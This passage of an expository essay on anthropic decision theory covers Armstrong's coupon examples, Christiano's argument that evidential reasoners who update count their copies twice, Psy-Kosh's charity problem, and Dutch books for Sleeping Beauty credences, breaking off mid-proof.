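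Paying remains hard to accept, since she knows the coin landed Heads and she will get nothing back. One reader told Dai that he did not care what happens in worlds other than the actual one. Dai replied that anyone who expects to meet such offers would want her later self to care, because this makes her better off now. That is a good reason to commit in advance, but it is less persuasive for someone who had never thought about such offers and first hears of Omega when it asks her for the money.

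### Armstrong's coupon

Armstrong applies the same approach to copies and calls it anthropic decision theory (ADT). ADT uses only the prior, the agent's preferences and the fact that identical copies decide alike, all of which thirders and halfers agree on. In his main example, a machine offers Beauty a coupon each time she wakes. The coupon pays £1 if the coin landed Tails, and she must decide the highest price x she would pay.

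Suppose she values the total that her copies receive. Under Tails two copies gain 1 − x each, and under Heads one copy loses x. The expected value of buying is

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should buy at any price below 2/3. If she values the average over her copies, the two gains under Tails count as one, and the expected value is

1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x,

so she should stop at 1/2. A thirder and a halfer who each considered a single coupon would pay these same two prices. Yet neither calculation uses a credence that today is Monday, or any other credence about which copy she is.

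To get from Sunday's calculation to Monday's purchase, Armstrong also assumes that an agent can commit herself to a later decision unless her later self will have forgotten the commitment or will want something else. She might leave money in escrow, make a public promise or resolve to be consistent. On Sunday, Beauty can bind her Monday and Tuesday selves in this way, but on Monday she cannot bind her Tuesday self, who will have forgotten any commitment she made that day.

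In the incubator version of the problem, a machine creates one or two people depending on the coin, so there is no original Beauty to make a commitment beforehand. Armstrong argues that this history should make no difference to the choice. Suppose Beauty has also lost all memory of her life before Monday but keeps her preferences and her knowledge of the set-up, and someone offers to sell her the memories back for long enough to decide about the coupon. It seems that she should not pay, because she would learn nothing useful from them. If so, people from the incubator should choose as a common ancestor would have planned. However, she would learn from the memories that a plan once existed, so someone who thinks that plans bind only those who made them can reject this inference.

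The average also depends on whom she includes in it. Suppose that Ω other people exist however the coin lands, and that she cares about the average over everyone. Buying the coupon adds 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω) under Tails and subtracts x/(1 + Ω) under Heads, so her highest price is

x = 2(1 + Ω) / (4 + 3Ω).

This is 1/2 when there is nobody else, 4/7 with one other person and about 0.65 with ten, and it approaches 2/3 as Ω grows. Armstrong calls this dependence on Ω closely analogous to the way SSA's answers depend on the reference class. In fact the match is exact, because SSA's credence in Tails equals x when the reference class includes the same Ω people. The choice of reference class, which looks arbitrary in a theory of belief, becomes a choice of whom to care about, and people expect that to vary from one person to another.

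### Selfish copies

Armstrong finds selfishness harder to define than altruism. A selfish agent must care about some later version of herself, or she would have no reason to decide anything, and there is more than one way to define which versions count.

To separate them, he names the two possible copies Beauty and Snow White. Under Heads only one of them exists, and it is equally likely to be either. Under Tails both exist. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about the person physically continuous with her, so she doesn't value Snow White's money even if only Snow White exists. A psychologically selfish Beauty also ignores Snow White when both exist, but under Heads she cares about whichever of them exists, since that person has exactly her mind. If everyone who exists buys the coupon, Beauty's payoffs are as follows.

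| What happens | Prior | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

The physically selfish agent has an expected payoff of 1/2 − 3x/4, so it will pay up to 2/3. The psychologically selfish agent has an expected payoff of 1/2 − x, so it will pay up to 1/2.

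Each selfish copy prefers that the money go to her, so Sunday's Beauty cannot simply commit them to a joint plan. Armstrong instead uses the principle that agents should make the same decisions in two situations if the possible joint decisions and each agent's utilities are the same in both. The psychologically selfish agent has the same payoffs as someone who values the average. The physically selfish agent has half the expected payoff of someone who values the total, and halving every payoff changes no decision. A causal decision theorist can object that considering only joint decisions already assumes evidential reasoning. Armstrong replies that such a theorist would still want everyone else to follow the principle, including her own future copies.

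The zero in the table is also odd. To use it, Beauty must adopt a standpoint that includes the possibility of not existing, and evaluate a world in which she was never born. Armstrong doubts that a veil of ignorance can extend to one's own existence. He concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents who can change their own definition of it will have a motive to do so.

The definition makes a large difference in the Presumptuous Philosopher problem. Suppose the small universe contains one philosopher and the large one contains N. Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher will bet on the large universe only at even odds, which removes the paradox. That follows if he is psychologically selfish. If he is physically selfish, and any of the N could equally well have been the one in the small universe, he has only a 1/N chance of existing there and losing the bet. He will then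 accept odds of N to 1, so the paradox returns.

ADT also covers agents who are not exact copies. Armstrong defines a self-confirming linking as a restriction on two agents' joint decisions that comes true if both believe it. For identical agents, "we will decide alike" is such a linking, but "we will decide differently" is not. An ADT agent accepts a linking with anyone who would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the ordinary prior. Suppose each Beauty devotes her winnings to one shared cause but has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour, in which case it is worth five pence more to her. They can still rely on deciding alike when the price is below £2/3 or more than five pence above it. Between those prices, neither will buy, but only because neither assumes in advance that the other will decide as she does. Less similar agents may have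 several linkings that favour different parties, and ADT needs a separate account of how they should divide the gains.

### From belief to value

Dai had drawn the general conclusion in *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher* that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". In his example, two theories of the universe, T1 and T2, are equally likely beforehand, but T2 implies a trillion times as many observers as T1. A one-dollar experiment would tell them apart. If people skip the experiment and assume T2 when T1 is true, someone will die in an accident.

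Agents in T2 worlds face the choice a trillion times as often, so a policy of skipping the experiment saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills. This case for skipping doesn't require anyone to be nearly certain of T2. It depends on whether enough tiny benefits can outweigh a death, which people disagree about even if they have no interest in copies. One reader noticed that this also gives anyone attracted to SIA a new way to test it. On the prior, skipping the experiment means taking a 50% risk of killing someone to save oneself a dollar. Those who find that monstrous have a reason to doubt either SIA or the simple adding up of benefits.

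Armstrong treats the Doomsday argument in the same way. The argument says that we should expect humanity to die out fairly soon, because we are more likely to find ourselves among the first hundred billion people if there will not be many more. Suppose that humanity survives with probability 1/2 and will then number 1,000 billion people in all, and otherwise 100 billion. Someone who wants to raise the average welfare of all humans can have a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives, or one that pays £1 if an unrelated fair coin lands Heads. The average gain, in billionths of a pound, is

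- survival coupon: 1/2 × 1/1,000 = 0.0005
- coin coupon: 1/2 × (1/2 × 1/1,000 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 0.00275.

She should take the coin coupon, as someone who expected doom would, even though she gives survival a probability of exactly 1/2. She prefers the coin because a pound changes the average more when it is shared among fewer people.

One of Dai's readers thought he had the order backwards, since ethics should rest on a theory of what is true. Another warned that once the two are linked, a strong but mistaken intuition about either will spread to the other. A third complained that UDT leaves all the original questions to an unspecified "preference" without answering them. This last complaint has some merit. Someone who wakes and wants to know how surprised to be if it turns out to be Tuesday can't learn that from a list of the prices she should pay. And anyone who holds that there is a fact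 about Beauty's proper credence will think the dispute between 1/3 and 1/2 has only been renamed, with total and average in place of SIA and SSA.

One reason to think there is such a fact is that a person who lived through many duplications would remember a definite frequency of outcomes. Dai answered with a case in which that frequency is a poor guide to action. In each round, researchers copy a man, A, twice to make B and C. Each of the three guesses whether he is A, with no way to tell. The researchers then make a fresh copy of each man, give a cake to the fresh copy of anyone who guessed correctly, and delete everybody except A. The survivor remembers being A in every round, yet the policy "guess that I am A" yields one cake per round, while "guess that I am not" yields two. One can object that deleting the others biases the survivor's memories. But if nobody is deleted, different people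 remember different frequencies, and one still has to decide how much each of them counts.

Armstrong points out that ADT still works with infinitely many observers, where SIA and SSA fail, as long as the agent's utilities are bounded. If she values a total that has no upper limit, her stakes grow with the population and her expected values can diverge, just as SIA's weights do.

### When concern behaves like a prior

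Choices depend on a world's probability and on the agent's concern for what happens there only through their product. To write this in general, let c_h(w) be the value she places, in world w, on giving £1 to every agent in state h. If she values payments separately and her act at h affects only those agents, the part of V that depends on it is

Σ P(w) × c_h(w) × u(w, a).

She bets as though her credence in w were proportional to P(w) × c_h(w). Someone who values the total has c_h(w) = n_h(w), while someone who values the average over N(w) people has c_h(w) = n_h(w)/N(w), which is the SSA factor. Gunter's weights μ, which represented how strongly to expect to be each agent, here represent how much she cares about each agent.

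Nothing so far makes these apparent credences fit together over time. They do so if, in every world, the weight of a type equals the summed weights of the types it develops into:

c_h(w) = Σ c_h′(w),

where h′ runs over the successors of h and each successor comes from only one earlier type. The products P(w) × c_h′(w) then form a single distribution, up to scale, over pairs of a world and a successor. Adding up over the successors gives the credences at h, and conditioning on one of them gives the credences there, so the martingale condition holds as well. It does no harm if the two sides differ by a factor that is the same in every world, since rescaling removes it.

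In Duplicate Sleeping Beauty, three ways of caring about copies give the following weights, with Heads first and Tails second.

| Who receives £1 | Total over copies | Average over living copies | Total over whole lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty on Sunday | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Every Beauty on Monday | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| The Beauty in room 1 on Tuesday | 1, 1 | 1, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| The Beauty in room 2 on Tuesday | 0, 1 | 0, 1/2 | 0, 1 |

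From Monday to Tuesday, the weights add up correctly in all three columns. From Sunday to Monday, they fail to add up only in the first column, where the Tails weight grows from 1 to 2 while the Heads weight stays at 1. Weights that give each new copy the original's full weight therefore cannot act as one prior across a duplication. Weights can do so if they divide the original's share among the copies or count the copies before they exist.

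A Beauty who values the total will pay up to 1/2 for a coupon on Sunday and up to 2/3 on Monday, and she can foresee this change. If she is updateless, both prices are part of one plan, because under Tails she buys once on Sunday but twice on Monday. The last column is also less strange as a description of how much she cares about each outcome than as a belief that a fair coin has a 2/3 chance of landing Tails. If the Sunday coupon pays out before the duplication and the researchers copy Beauty's purse along with her, each pound in the purse on Sunday night becomes two pounds under Tails, so a Beauty who values the total should pay up to 2/3 on Sunday as well. If the money is in a bank account that the copies share, she should pay only up to 1/2.

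One can make the first column add up by doubling Sunday's weights to 2 and 2, which leaves the odds unchanged, and adding an empty state with weight 1 under Heads on Monday. This state corresponds to the copy that the researchers create and immediately delete. For an agent who treats the weights as concern, the empty state makes no difference, because nobody in it chooses anything. An agent who treats them as credences has to say what she is assigning a probability to when she gives the empty state a weight.

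Armstrong gives an example of how far weights can depart from any prior. Ten coins are tossed in turn, each creating copies of the agent only if it lands Tails, and all the agents soon learn each result. The agent may value money differently depending on when her copies get it. For instance, she may care about what they receive after Heads, Tails, Heads, but care less or not at all once they know the fourth result. If her values can vary freely enough in this way, her bets can look like any sort of updating.

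If her concern falls by the same factor in every world, she is only discounting later payments, and her odds stay the same. The problem arises when her concern changes by different factors in different worlds. Suppose that after three tosses she values money equally whether the tenth coin will land Heads or Tails, but after the fourth toss, whichever way it lands, she values money three times as much in worlds where the tenth lands Heads. Her odds on the tenth coin then move from even to 3 to 1 in favour of Heads, even though she has no new evidence about that coin.

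Such an agent contradicts herself if she can save, because a pound she receives after the third toss and keeps until after the fourth must be worth at least as much to her as one she receives after the fourth. Her weights can only make sense for things she has to use at once, such as a meal.

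## Counting the copies twice

A causal reasoner who uses SIA counts her copies once, because their number affects her credences but she then considers only her own bet. An evidential reasoner includes her copies' bets when she evaluates her own, because she knows that they will decide as she does. If she has already used their number to set her credences, she counts them twice.

Let U(w, a) be the value of everything that happens in world w if every agent in state h does a. With her acts in other states held fixed, the best policy assigns to h the act that maximises

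Σ P(w) × U(w, a).

An evidential reasoner also judges a in each world by U(w, a). But if she uses SIA, she weights the worlds by her posterior, so she maximises

Σ P(w) × n_h(w) × U(w, a).

This leaves out a divisor, which is the same for every act as long as no act changes how many agents are in h. The factor n_h(w) should not be there. If each copy gets a separate payoff u(w, a) and the agent values the total, then U(w, a) is already n_h(w) × u(w, a). The extra factor weights each payoff by P(w) × n_h(w)², but finding the best policy requires a weight of P(w) × n_h(w).

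### Four ways to pair a credence with a decision rule

Suppose researchers offer Beauty a bet at each waking. She wins 20 if the coin landed Heads and loses 10 if it landed Tails. She faces the bet once under Heads and twice under Tails, so accepting every time has an ex ante value of 1/2 × 20 − 1/2 × 20 = 0.

Now let Beauty be a thirder who uses EDT and cares about the money from her other waking as much as the money from this one. She reasons that under Tails she will lose 10 twice, so to her the bet is worth

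1/3 × 20 − 2/3 × 20 = −20/3.

Beauty refuses the bet, and would need a prize of 40 to break even. Someone who considered a single bet would ask for 40 against a loss of 10 only if her credence in Heads were 1/5, so Beauty bets like a "fifther" although her credence is 1/3. This can cost her money. With a prize of 30, accepting every time has an ex ante value of 5, but she still refuses.

The table gives the same calculation for all four pairings. "No reweighting" means she keeps the prior for every world that contains someone in her state, so Heads stays at 1/2.

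| Credence and decision rule | Weight on a single payoff | Prize needed on Heads | Bets as if Heads had probability | Matches ex ante value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA, CDT | P(w) × n_h(w) | 20 | 1/3 | Yes |
| SIA, EDT | P(w) × n_h(w)² | 40 | 1/5 | No |
| No reweighting, CDT | P(w) | 10 | 1/2 | No |
| No reweighting, EDT | P(w) × n_h(w) | 20 | 1/3 | Yes |

The two matching pairings are well known, and each counts the wakings exactly once, either in the credence or in the payoff. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, traces them to work by Arntzenius, Draper and Pust, and Briggs. According to *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), a causal thirder always maximises her overall expected payout when payoffs add up across wakings, but a causal halfer sometimes does not.

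Beauty can also double count if she values the average over her copies rather than the total. The best policy then gives a single payoff the weight P(w), but an evidential thirder gives it P(w) × n_h(w), which again has one factor of n_h(w) too many. A causal thirder uses the correct weight, because her own bet changes the average by only 1/n_h(w) of her payoff. If Beauty cares only about her own winnings, she gives no value to her copies' bets, so she doesn't count the copies a second time.

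Believers in SSA can double count too. Suppose Beauty wakes on both days however the coin lands, but hears a bell on Tuesday if it landed Heads. If she wakes and hears no bell, SSA with all her wakings as the reference class halves the weight of Heads, so its probability becomes 1/3. If she then uses EDT, she again bets as if Heads had probability 1/5.

### A calculator that is right 99% of the time

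In *EDT with updating double counts*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano shows that the same error can arise from an everyday update. An agent gives a probability of 1/2 to a mathematical statement X, such as the claim that 139926 is a quadratic residue modulo 314159. She has a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, at random, and it outputs "true" for X. Someone offers her a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false.

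With a credence of 0.99 she should refuse, since on those odds she can risk at most $99 to win $1. Christiano shows that she will accept if four things hold:

- She is impartial, so she values the total that all her copies win.
- The universe is large enough to contain many copies of her facing the same choice. Christiano thinks this plausible, mainly because of interpretations of quantum mechanics without collapse.
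- She treats uncertainty about mathematics like uncertainty about any other fact.
- She first updates on what the calculator shows, and then chooses the act with the highest expected utility given that she performs it.

Let N be the number of copies with a calculator and this offer in prospect. If X is true, 0.99N of them saw "true", and together they win $0.99N. If X is false, 0.01N of them saw "true", and together they lose $10N. After updating, she calculates

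0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N ≈ 0.88N,

so the bet looks excellent. Before anyone uses a calculator, the policy of accepting is worth

1/2 × 0.99N − 1/2 × 10N ≈ −4.5N.

She will risk up to 0.99²/0.01² = 9,801 dollars to win one, which corresponds to a credence of about 99.99%.

Because there are N agents whether X is true or false, SIA and SSA, with all N copies as the reference class, both give the ordinary credence of 0.99. Giving up SIA would therefore not solve the problem, which comes from combining ordinary conditioning with EDT. Christiano describes the agent as updating twice on what the calculator shows, once when she forms her belief about X and again when she asks how many copies would have seen "true".

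One commenter defended the agent. If every copy instead bet on whatever its own calculator showed, with $10 to win and $1,000 to lose, 0.99N copies would win and 0.01N would lose, whether or not X is true. The total would be −0.1N dollars, so everyone should refuse. In the original problem, only copies who saw "true" can bet. If X is true, the 1% whose calculators are wrong therefore lose nothing, and the commenter counted this as a real gain that EDT is right to include. But if X is false, the 99% whose calculators are right win nothing either. With these stakes, the policy of betting only on "true" still loses money, since its expected value beforehand is 1/2 × 9.9N − 1/2 × 10N = −0.05N dollars.

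This variation shows how much the agent's willingness to bet depends on whose bets she counts. The table gives the largest loss she will risk to win $1.

| Whose bets she counts | After updating, credence 0.99 | Without updating, credence 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only her own | $99 | $1 |
| Every copy who saw "true" | $9,801 | $99 |
| Every copy, each betting on what its calculator shows | $99 | $99 |

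The right answer is $99. Updating gives her the wrong answer only if she counts exactly the copies who share her evidence. In the last row her credence has no effect, because the copies win and lose the same amounts whether X is true or false.

Another commenter thinks reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat acts that precede reward, would produce the error without any explicit reasoning. Suppose many identical programs play repeatedly, and each receives the group's total as its reward. In each round, the offer goes either to those who saw "true" or to those who saw "false". A winning group is 99 times as large as a losing one, and its size counts twice, once in the total reward and again in the number of programs that learn from it. The programs would learn to take bets that lose money on average.

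### Creating copies after a win

In "buy and copy", a case from the comments on Christiano's post, SIA and EDT lead to an even stranger result. An agent cares only about how much money a charity receives. She can give it $10 now, or spend the $10 on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. She can also cheaply create up to 1,000 copies of herself in any state of mind she likes.

She considers the following policy. She will buy the ticket, and if it loses she will create no copies. If it wins, she will donate the $100 and then create 1,000 copies who are in exactly her present state, wondering whether to commit to this policy. Under the policy, the winning world contains 1,001 agents in her state, and the losing world contains one. Given that she commits, SIA gives winning a probability of

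0.01 × 1,001 / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 10.01/11 = 0.91.

She therefore values the policy at $91 and prefers it to giving $10. Its ex ante value is $1.

The charity receives $100 once, however many copies there are, so finding the best policy requires no factor for the number of copies, and SIA's single factor is one too many. The agent's act also changes that factor, so she can make herself confident of winning by choosing what to do after a win, even though the ticket's chance stays at 1%.

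The commenter considered this a fairly decisive argument against combining SIA with EDT, though perhaps someone could adjust the combination to avoid it. The commenter later thought a more complicated scheme works against SSA with EDT.

### Ten people and a coin

A problem devised by Psy-Kosh, a LessWrong contributor, has no copies and no memory loss. Ten people who want to help a charity go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. If it lands Heads, the organiser makes one of them, chosen at random, a "decider". If it lands Tails, nine of them become deciders. Each person learns only her own status, and each decider then answers yes or no. The charity receives the following:

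- If every decider answers yes: $100 under Heads and $1,000 under Tails.
- If every decider answers no: $700 either way.
- If the deciders disagree: nothing.

Before the toss, a plan to answer yes is worth 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 1,000 = $550, which is less than the $700 for answering no, so the group should plan to answer no. Suppose you then learn that you are a decider. The chance of this was 1/10 under Heads and 9/10 under Tails, so your credence in Tails rises to 0.9. A yes from everyone now seems to be worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $910, which is more than $700.

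Both figures are correct, but they average over different things. Imagine 100 games, half of them Heads, in which everyone answers yes. The Heads games have 50 deciders between them and the Tails games have 450. Averaged over games, the donation is $550. Averaged over the 500 deciders, the donation in the decider's own game is

(50 × 100 + 450 × 1,000) / 500 = $910.

The second average counts every $1,000 donation nine times, once for each decider. The charity receives it only once.

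The credence of 0.9 is correct, since 450 of the 500 deciders are in Tails games. It would lead to the right choice if each decider were paid separately, receiving $700 for a no and, for a yes, $100 in Heads or $1,000 in Tails. Before the toss, yes would then be worth 1/2 × 1/10 × 100 + 1/2 × 9/10 × 1,000 = $455 to each person, and no would be worth $350. These are half the updated values of $910 and $700, because each person has a 1/2 chance of being a decider, so the choice after updating agrees with the best plan.

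Readers disagreed about whether Psy-Kosh's problem belongs with Sleeping Beauty. One reply under *Has anyone solved Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem?* argued that it is mathematically equivalent to a problem in which the coin flip determines whether nine copies of you are made. The formula supports this, because it depends only on how many people are in your state, not on how they got there. Another reply claimed that, for decision theory, being told you are not a decider is like dying. The comparison seems unnecessary, because the non-deciders are still alive and could check the calculation themselves.

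The difficulty remains under CDT. If you expect any other deciders to answer yes, a yes from you is worth $910 and a no only 0.1 × $700 = $70, because a no causes disagreement under Tails. If you expect them to answer no, a no is worth $700 and a yes only 0.1 × $100 = $10. Each plan is therefore stable once people expect it, and CDT does not require the group to settle on the better one. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* points to similar failures of coordination between Beauty's past and future selves, and finds that they disappear when payoffs are additive. Payoffs are not additive in Psy-Kosh's problem, since one dissenting vote can cancel the whole donation.

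A decider can also keep both her credence and the assumption that everyone decides alike if she claims only part of the credit. Armstrong notes that an agent's choice depends on how much responsibility she takes for a joint decision. If each of n deciders takes 1/n of it, the two answers are worth

- yes: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1,000/9 = 110
- no: 0.1 × 700 + 0.9 × 700/9 = 140.

The ratio is the same as 550 to 700, because dividing by n cancels the factor that the update introduced. But it is hard to say why a decider has caused only a ninth of a donation that she could have blocked alone.

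The division is less artificial if the organiser instead picks one decider at random and follows her answer. Under Heads the sole decider is certain to be picked, and under Tails each has a 1/9 chance. If a decider then learns that her answer is the one that counts, an ordinary update changes her 9 to 1 odds for Tails to even odds. Yes is then worth $550 again, which removes the error that the earlier update seemed to cause.

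### Which count to remove

If the agent drops the update and evaluates her acts with the prior, the extra factor never arises. In the calculator case, she gives X a probability of 1/2, counts the copies who saw "true", and gets the correct limit of $99. The drawback is that she still uses a probability of 1/2 for X in her calculation even after a reliable calculator has shown that X is true.

A milder version only excludes the worlds that contain nobody in her state. One of Christiano's readers points out that this makes her behaviour depend on the size of the universe. If the universe is large and varied, every world contains somebody who sees each possible result, so she excludes nothing and acts updatelessly. If it is small, she does exclude worlds, and she then stops caring about copies of herself who do not exist. This can change her choice in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem,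 where she sees what a predictor has put into two boxes before she decides whether to take one or both. Christiano replies that she should exclude only the worlds that her decision does not affect, and excluding those never changes what she does.

The milder version also fails when an agent's decision is linked to the decisions of people with different evidence. In another example from the comments, Y1 and Y2 are independent mathematical claims, each with a probability of 1/2, and X is the claim that both are true. Half of an agent's copies try to prove Y1 and half try to prove Y2, and each attempt succeeds if the claim is true. An agent who has proved Y1 gives X a probability of 1/2. She assumes that those who have proved Y2 will bet as she does, since their position mirrors hers. All N copies therefore bet and win if X is true, but if it is false, only the half who proved Y1 bet, and they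 lose. As a result, she will risk up to $2 to win $1.

Before anyone attempts a proof, X has a probability of 1/4, and the probability that exactly one claim is true is 1/2. Betting $2 to win $1 is then worth

1/4 × N × 1 − 1/2 × N/2 × 2 = −N/4.

Her policy should be to accept only even odds. Excluding worlds does not help her. Nobody has proved Y1 in a world where it is false, so she still raises her probability for X to 1/2. Using the original prior gives the right odds, but then she must not update on a proof either. Another reader asked whether someone who gives up updating can still learn more mathematics or think of new hypotheses. The example suggests that she needs another account of how such discoveries should affect her choices. The commenter who gave the example thinks the case against updating on proofs is weaker than the case against updating on observations, partly because "buy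 and copy" does not seem to have a mathematical counterpart.

One way to avoid counting the copies twice is to drop EDT. An agent who uses SIA or ordinary conditioning and considers only her own bet gets the calculator problem and the additive versions of Sleeping Beauty right. A commenter on Christiano's post argues that his argument counts against updating under any non-causal theory, whereas CDT without commitments needs to update on observations to behave reasonably in ordinary cases. But an agent who drops EDT loses the link between her decision and her copies' decisions, and she needs that link in Psy-Kosh's problem. Armstrong adds that causal reasoners will not cooperate with anyone when their decisions have no causal connection. Two copies who reason this way in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, will therefore betray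 each other even though they know that they will choose alike.

**Treat updating as a description of the calculation.** This is Christiano's own proposal. An evidential reasoner should use her prior to compare the acts available to someone with her nature and observations. For a bet that wins $1 and loses L dollars, the value of accepting is

1/2 × 0.99N × 1 − 1/2 × 0.01N × L = N/2 × (0.99 − 0.01L).

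The expression in brackets is the calculation an ordinary bettor does after updating to 0.99. On this view, updating appears in the result and is not a step the agent takes first. If a belief is the odds at which one would bet, her belief in X is 99%, but this belief is an output of EDT. Considerations such as simplicity still help to determine the prior.

Christiano's reason is that the usual arguments for updating are themselves about decisions. Some rely on counting the observers across possible worlds who would have made an observation, and others show that an agent who does not update will accept losing bets. He thinks both can guide how we bet, or perhaps what we expect to see next, but not which probabilities an impartial agent should use in a calculation that already counts her copies.

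Christiano treats part of the remaining disagreement about updatelessness as a question of values. Suppose an agent splits into copies A and B, who will live in separate but otherwise identical worlds, each with a button. If A presses hers, she loses $1 and B gains $2, while B's button does nothing. If neither knows which copy she is, both should press. If each first learns which she is, A should press only if she cares about B. Christiano notes that both would gain by committing to value each other's welfare, and that they are unusually well placed to do so because they begin as the same person. He is less sure about cases where only one of the two exists.

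The proposal has a drawback for anyone who wants beliefs for some purpose other than betting. In a passage quoted in DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is surprised that people adjust their epistemology to bet in a particular way instead of simply betting that way. DiGiovanni keeps both the update and EDT, and accepts the bets that follow unless the agent has committed herself beforehand. A halfer who uses EDT can ask for a prize of 20 at each waking and still expect to find the coin showing Heads half the time. If her belief is defined by her bets, that expectation has to be 1/3 while she cares about both wakings, and 1/2 if she comes to value only their average.

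## Which credences survive a series of bets

Bets can test a belief without defining it. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time but that together lose her money in every world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to a passing remark by Frank Ramsey, who was arguing that degrees of belief should obey the axioms of probability. Later philosophers used Dutch books to argue that beliefs should change by conditioning.

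Take Bob again, whose credence in "both Heads" should rise from 1/4 to 1/2 if he learns that the first of the two coins landed Heads. Suppose he plans to ignore the news and stay at 1/4. A bookmaker who knows this offers him three deals:

- Before the news, Bob pays $40 for a ticket worth $80 if both coins land Heads, with a full refund if the first lands Tails.
- Also before the news, he bets $10 at even odds that the first coin landed Heads.
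- If the first coin did land Heads, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for $20, which is a quarter of $80.

Each deal is fair by Bob's credences at the time, and he would want it if it paid him a few cents more. If the first coin landed Heads, he loses $20 on the ticket and wins $10 on the side bet. If it landed Tails, he gets his refund and loses $10 on the side bet. He loses $10 either way. If he had planned to condition, he would have asked $40 for the ticket and lost nothing on it.

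Bob makes each of these deals at most once in any world. If he might have copies by the time of the last deal, each copy would make that deal, and his losses would depend on the number of copies.

### One bet for every copy

A commenter on *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result* describes a short series of bets for Duplicate Sleeping Beauty. Beauty uses causal decision theory and assigns Heads a credence of 1/2 on both Sunday and Monday. All her winnings and losses go into one account, such as a charitable fund that every copy cares about equally. The researchers duplicate the bookmaker along with her, so he doesn't know the room number either.

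| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −6 | +7 |
| Monday's bet, for each Beauty | +5 | −4 |
| Monday's bets together | +5 | −8 |
| Change in the account | −1 | −1 |

At a credence of 1/2, each bet has an expected value of 0.5, so Beauty accepts both. If her credence moves to 1/3 on Monday, she values Monday's bet at 1/3 × 5 − 2/3 × 4 = −1 and refuses it. She then holds only Sunday's bet, which had a positive expected value when she accepted it.

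The design goes back to Hitchcock (2004). Conitzer describes Hitchcock's Dutch book for the original problem: on Sunday Beauty stakes 15 at even odds on Tails, and at each waking she stakes 10 at even odds on Heads. She loses 5 however the coin lands. Bradley and Leitgeb objected that credences and betting odds can differ in such cases. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, found this objection unconvincing, but they had other worries about Hitchcock's argument and built a new Dutch book argument for 1/3 that avoids them.

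A Dutch book is a fair test only if Beauty knows when the bookmaker will approach her. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* credits Halpern with a Dutch book against thirders as well, but it doesn't meet this condition. On Sunday she would win 15 on Heads or lose 15 on Tails, and after waking she would lose 20 on Heads or win 10 on Tails. If she knows the bookmaker comes only on Monday, she learns the day from his arrival, so her credence in Heads rises to 1/2 and she refuses the second bet. If he comes at every waking, she wins 10 twice on Tails and ends up 5 ahead. She loses on both Heads and Tails only if she expects two visits on Tails and he makes one.

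The Dutch books in *simple dutch books versus sleeping beauty halfers* meet the requirement, and each targets a different kind of halfer. Lewis's halfer gives Heads 2/3 after learning that it is Monday. On Sunday she accepts a bet that loses 14 on Heads and wins 16 on Tails. Once she knows it is Monday, she accepts another that wins 11 on Heads and loses 19 on Tails, so she loses 3 either way. The same pair of bets works in the duplicate case if the bookmaker makes the later offer on Tuesday, and only to the Beauty in room 1.

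The double halfer keeps her credence in Heads at 1/2 after learning that it is Monday. The Dutch book against her needs no bet on Sunday. At each waking, she accepts a bet that wins 10 on Heads and loses 8 on Tails. On Monday, after making that bet and then learning the day, she accepts a second bet that loses 11 on Heads and wins 15 on Tails. Her total is 10 − 11 = −1 under Heads and 15 − 8 − 8 = −1 under Tails. Giving up her Sunday credence would not prevent the loss, which comes from the credences she holds on Monday before and after learning the day.

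### The credences that escape

For finitely many worlds, a theorem identifies all the credences that avoid a sure loss. Let q_h(c) be the credence that an agent in information state h gives to being at centred world c. A bookmaker's menu attaches a payoff b(c) to every centred world. A causal agent in state h accepts her part of the menu if

Σ q_h(c) × b(c) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the centred worlds in which someone is in state h. In each world the account changes by the total of b(c) over all the centred worlds it contains. The menu is a Dutch book if she accepts in every information state and the total is negative in every world that has any agents.

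According to the theorem, no Dutch book exists exactly when one probability distribution M over the populated worlds satisfies

q_h(c) × Σ M(v) × n_h(v) = M(w)

for every state h and every centred world c in that state, where w is the world containing c and the sum runs over all worlds v. If the sum is positive, we can divide by it. Each agent in state h within w then gets the same credence, and the credence in w as a whole is

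M(w) × n_h(w) / Σ M(v) × n_h(v).

This is the SIA formula with M in place of the prior. The same M must serve at every moment of the agent's life.

One half of the proof assumes that her credences come from some M. Let λ_h be Σ M(v) × n_h(v), the expected number of agents in state h according to M. If we multiply the acceptance condition for each h by λ_h and add the results, each payoff b(c) has the coefficient λ_h × q_h(c), which equals M(w). The sum is therefore the account's average gain across worlds, weighted by M. No term in the sum is negative, so the average cannot be negative, and the account cannot lose in every world.

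The other half compares two systems of linear conditions. The unknowns in the bookmaker's system are the payoffs b(c). He needs every acceptance condition to hold and every world's total to be negative. In the other system, the unknowns are weights of zero or more, a λ_h for each information state and a μ_w for each world, with at least one μ_w positive. They must satisfy

λ_h × q_h(c) = μ_w

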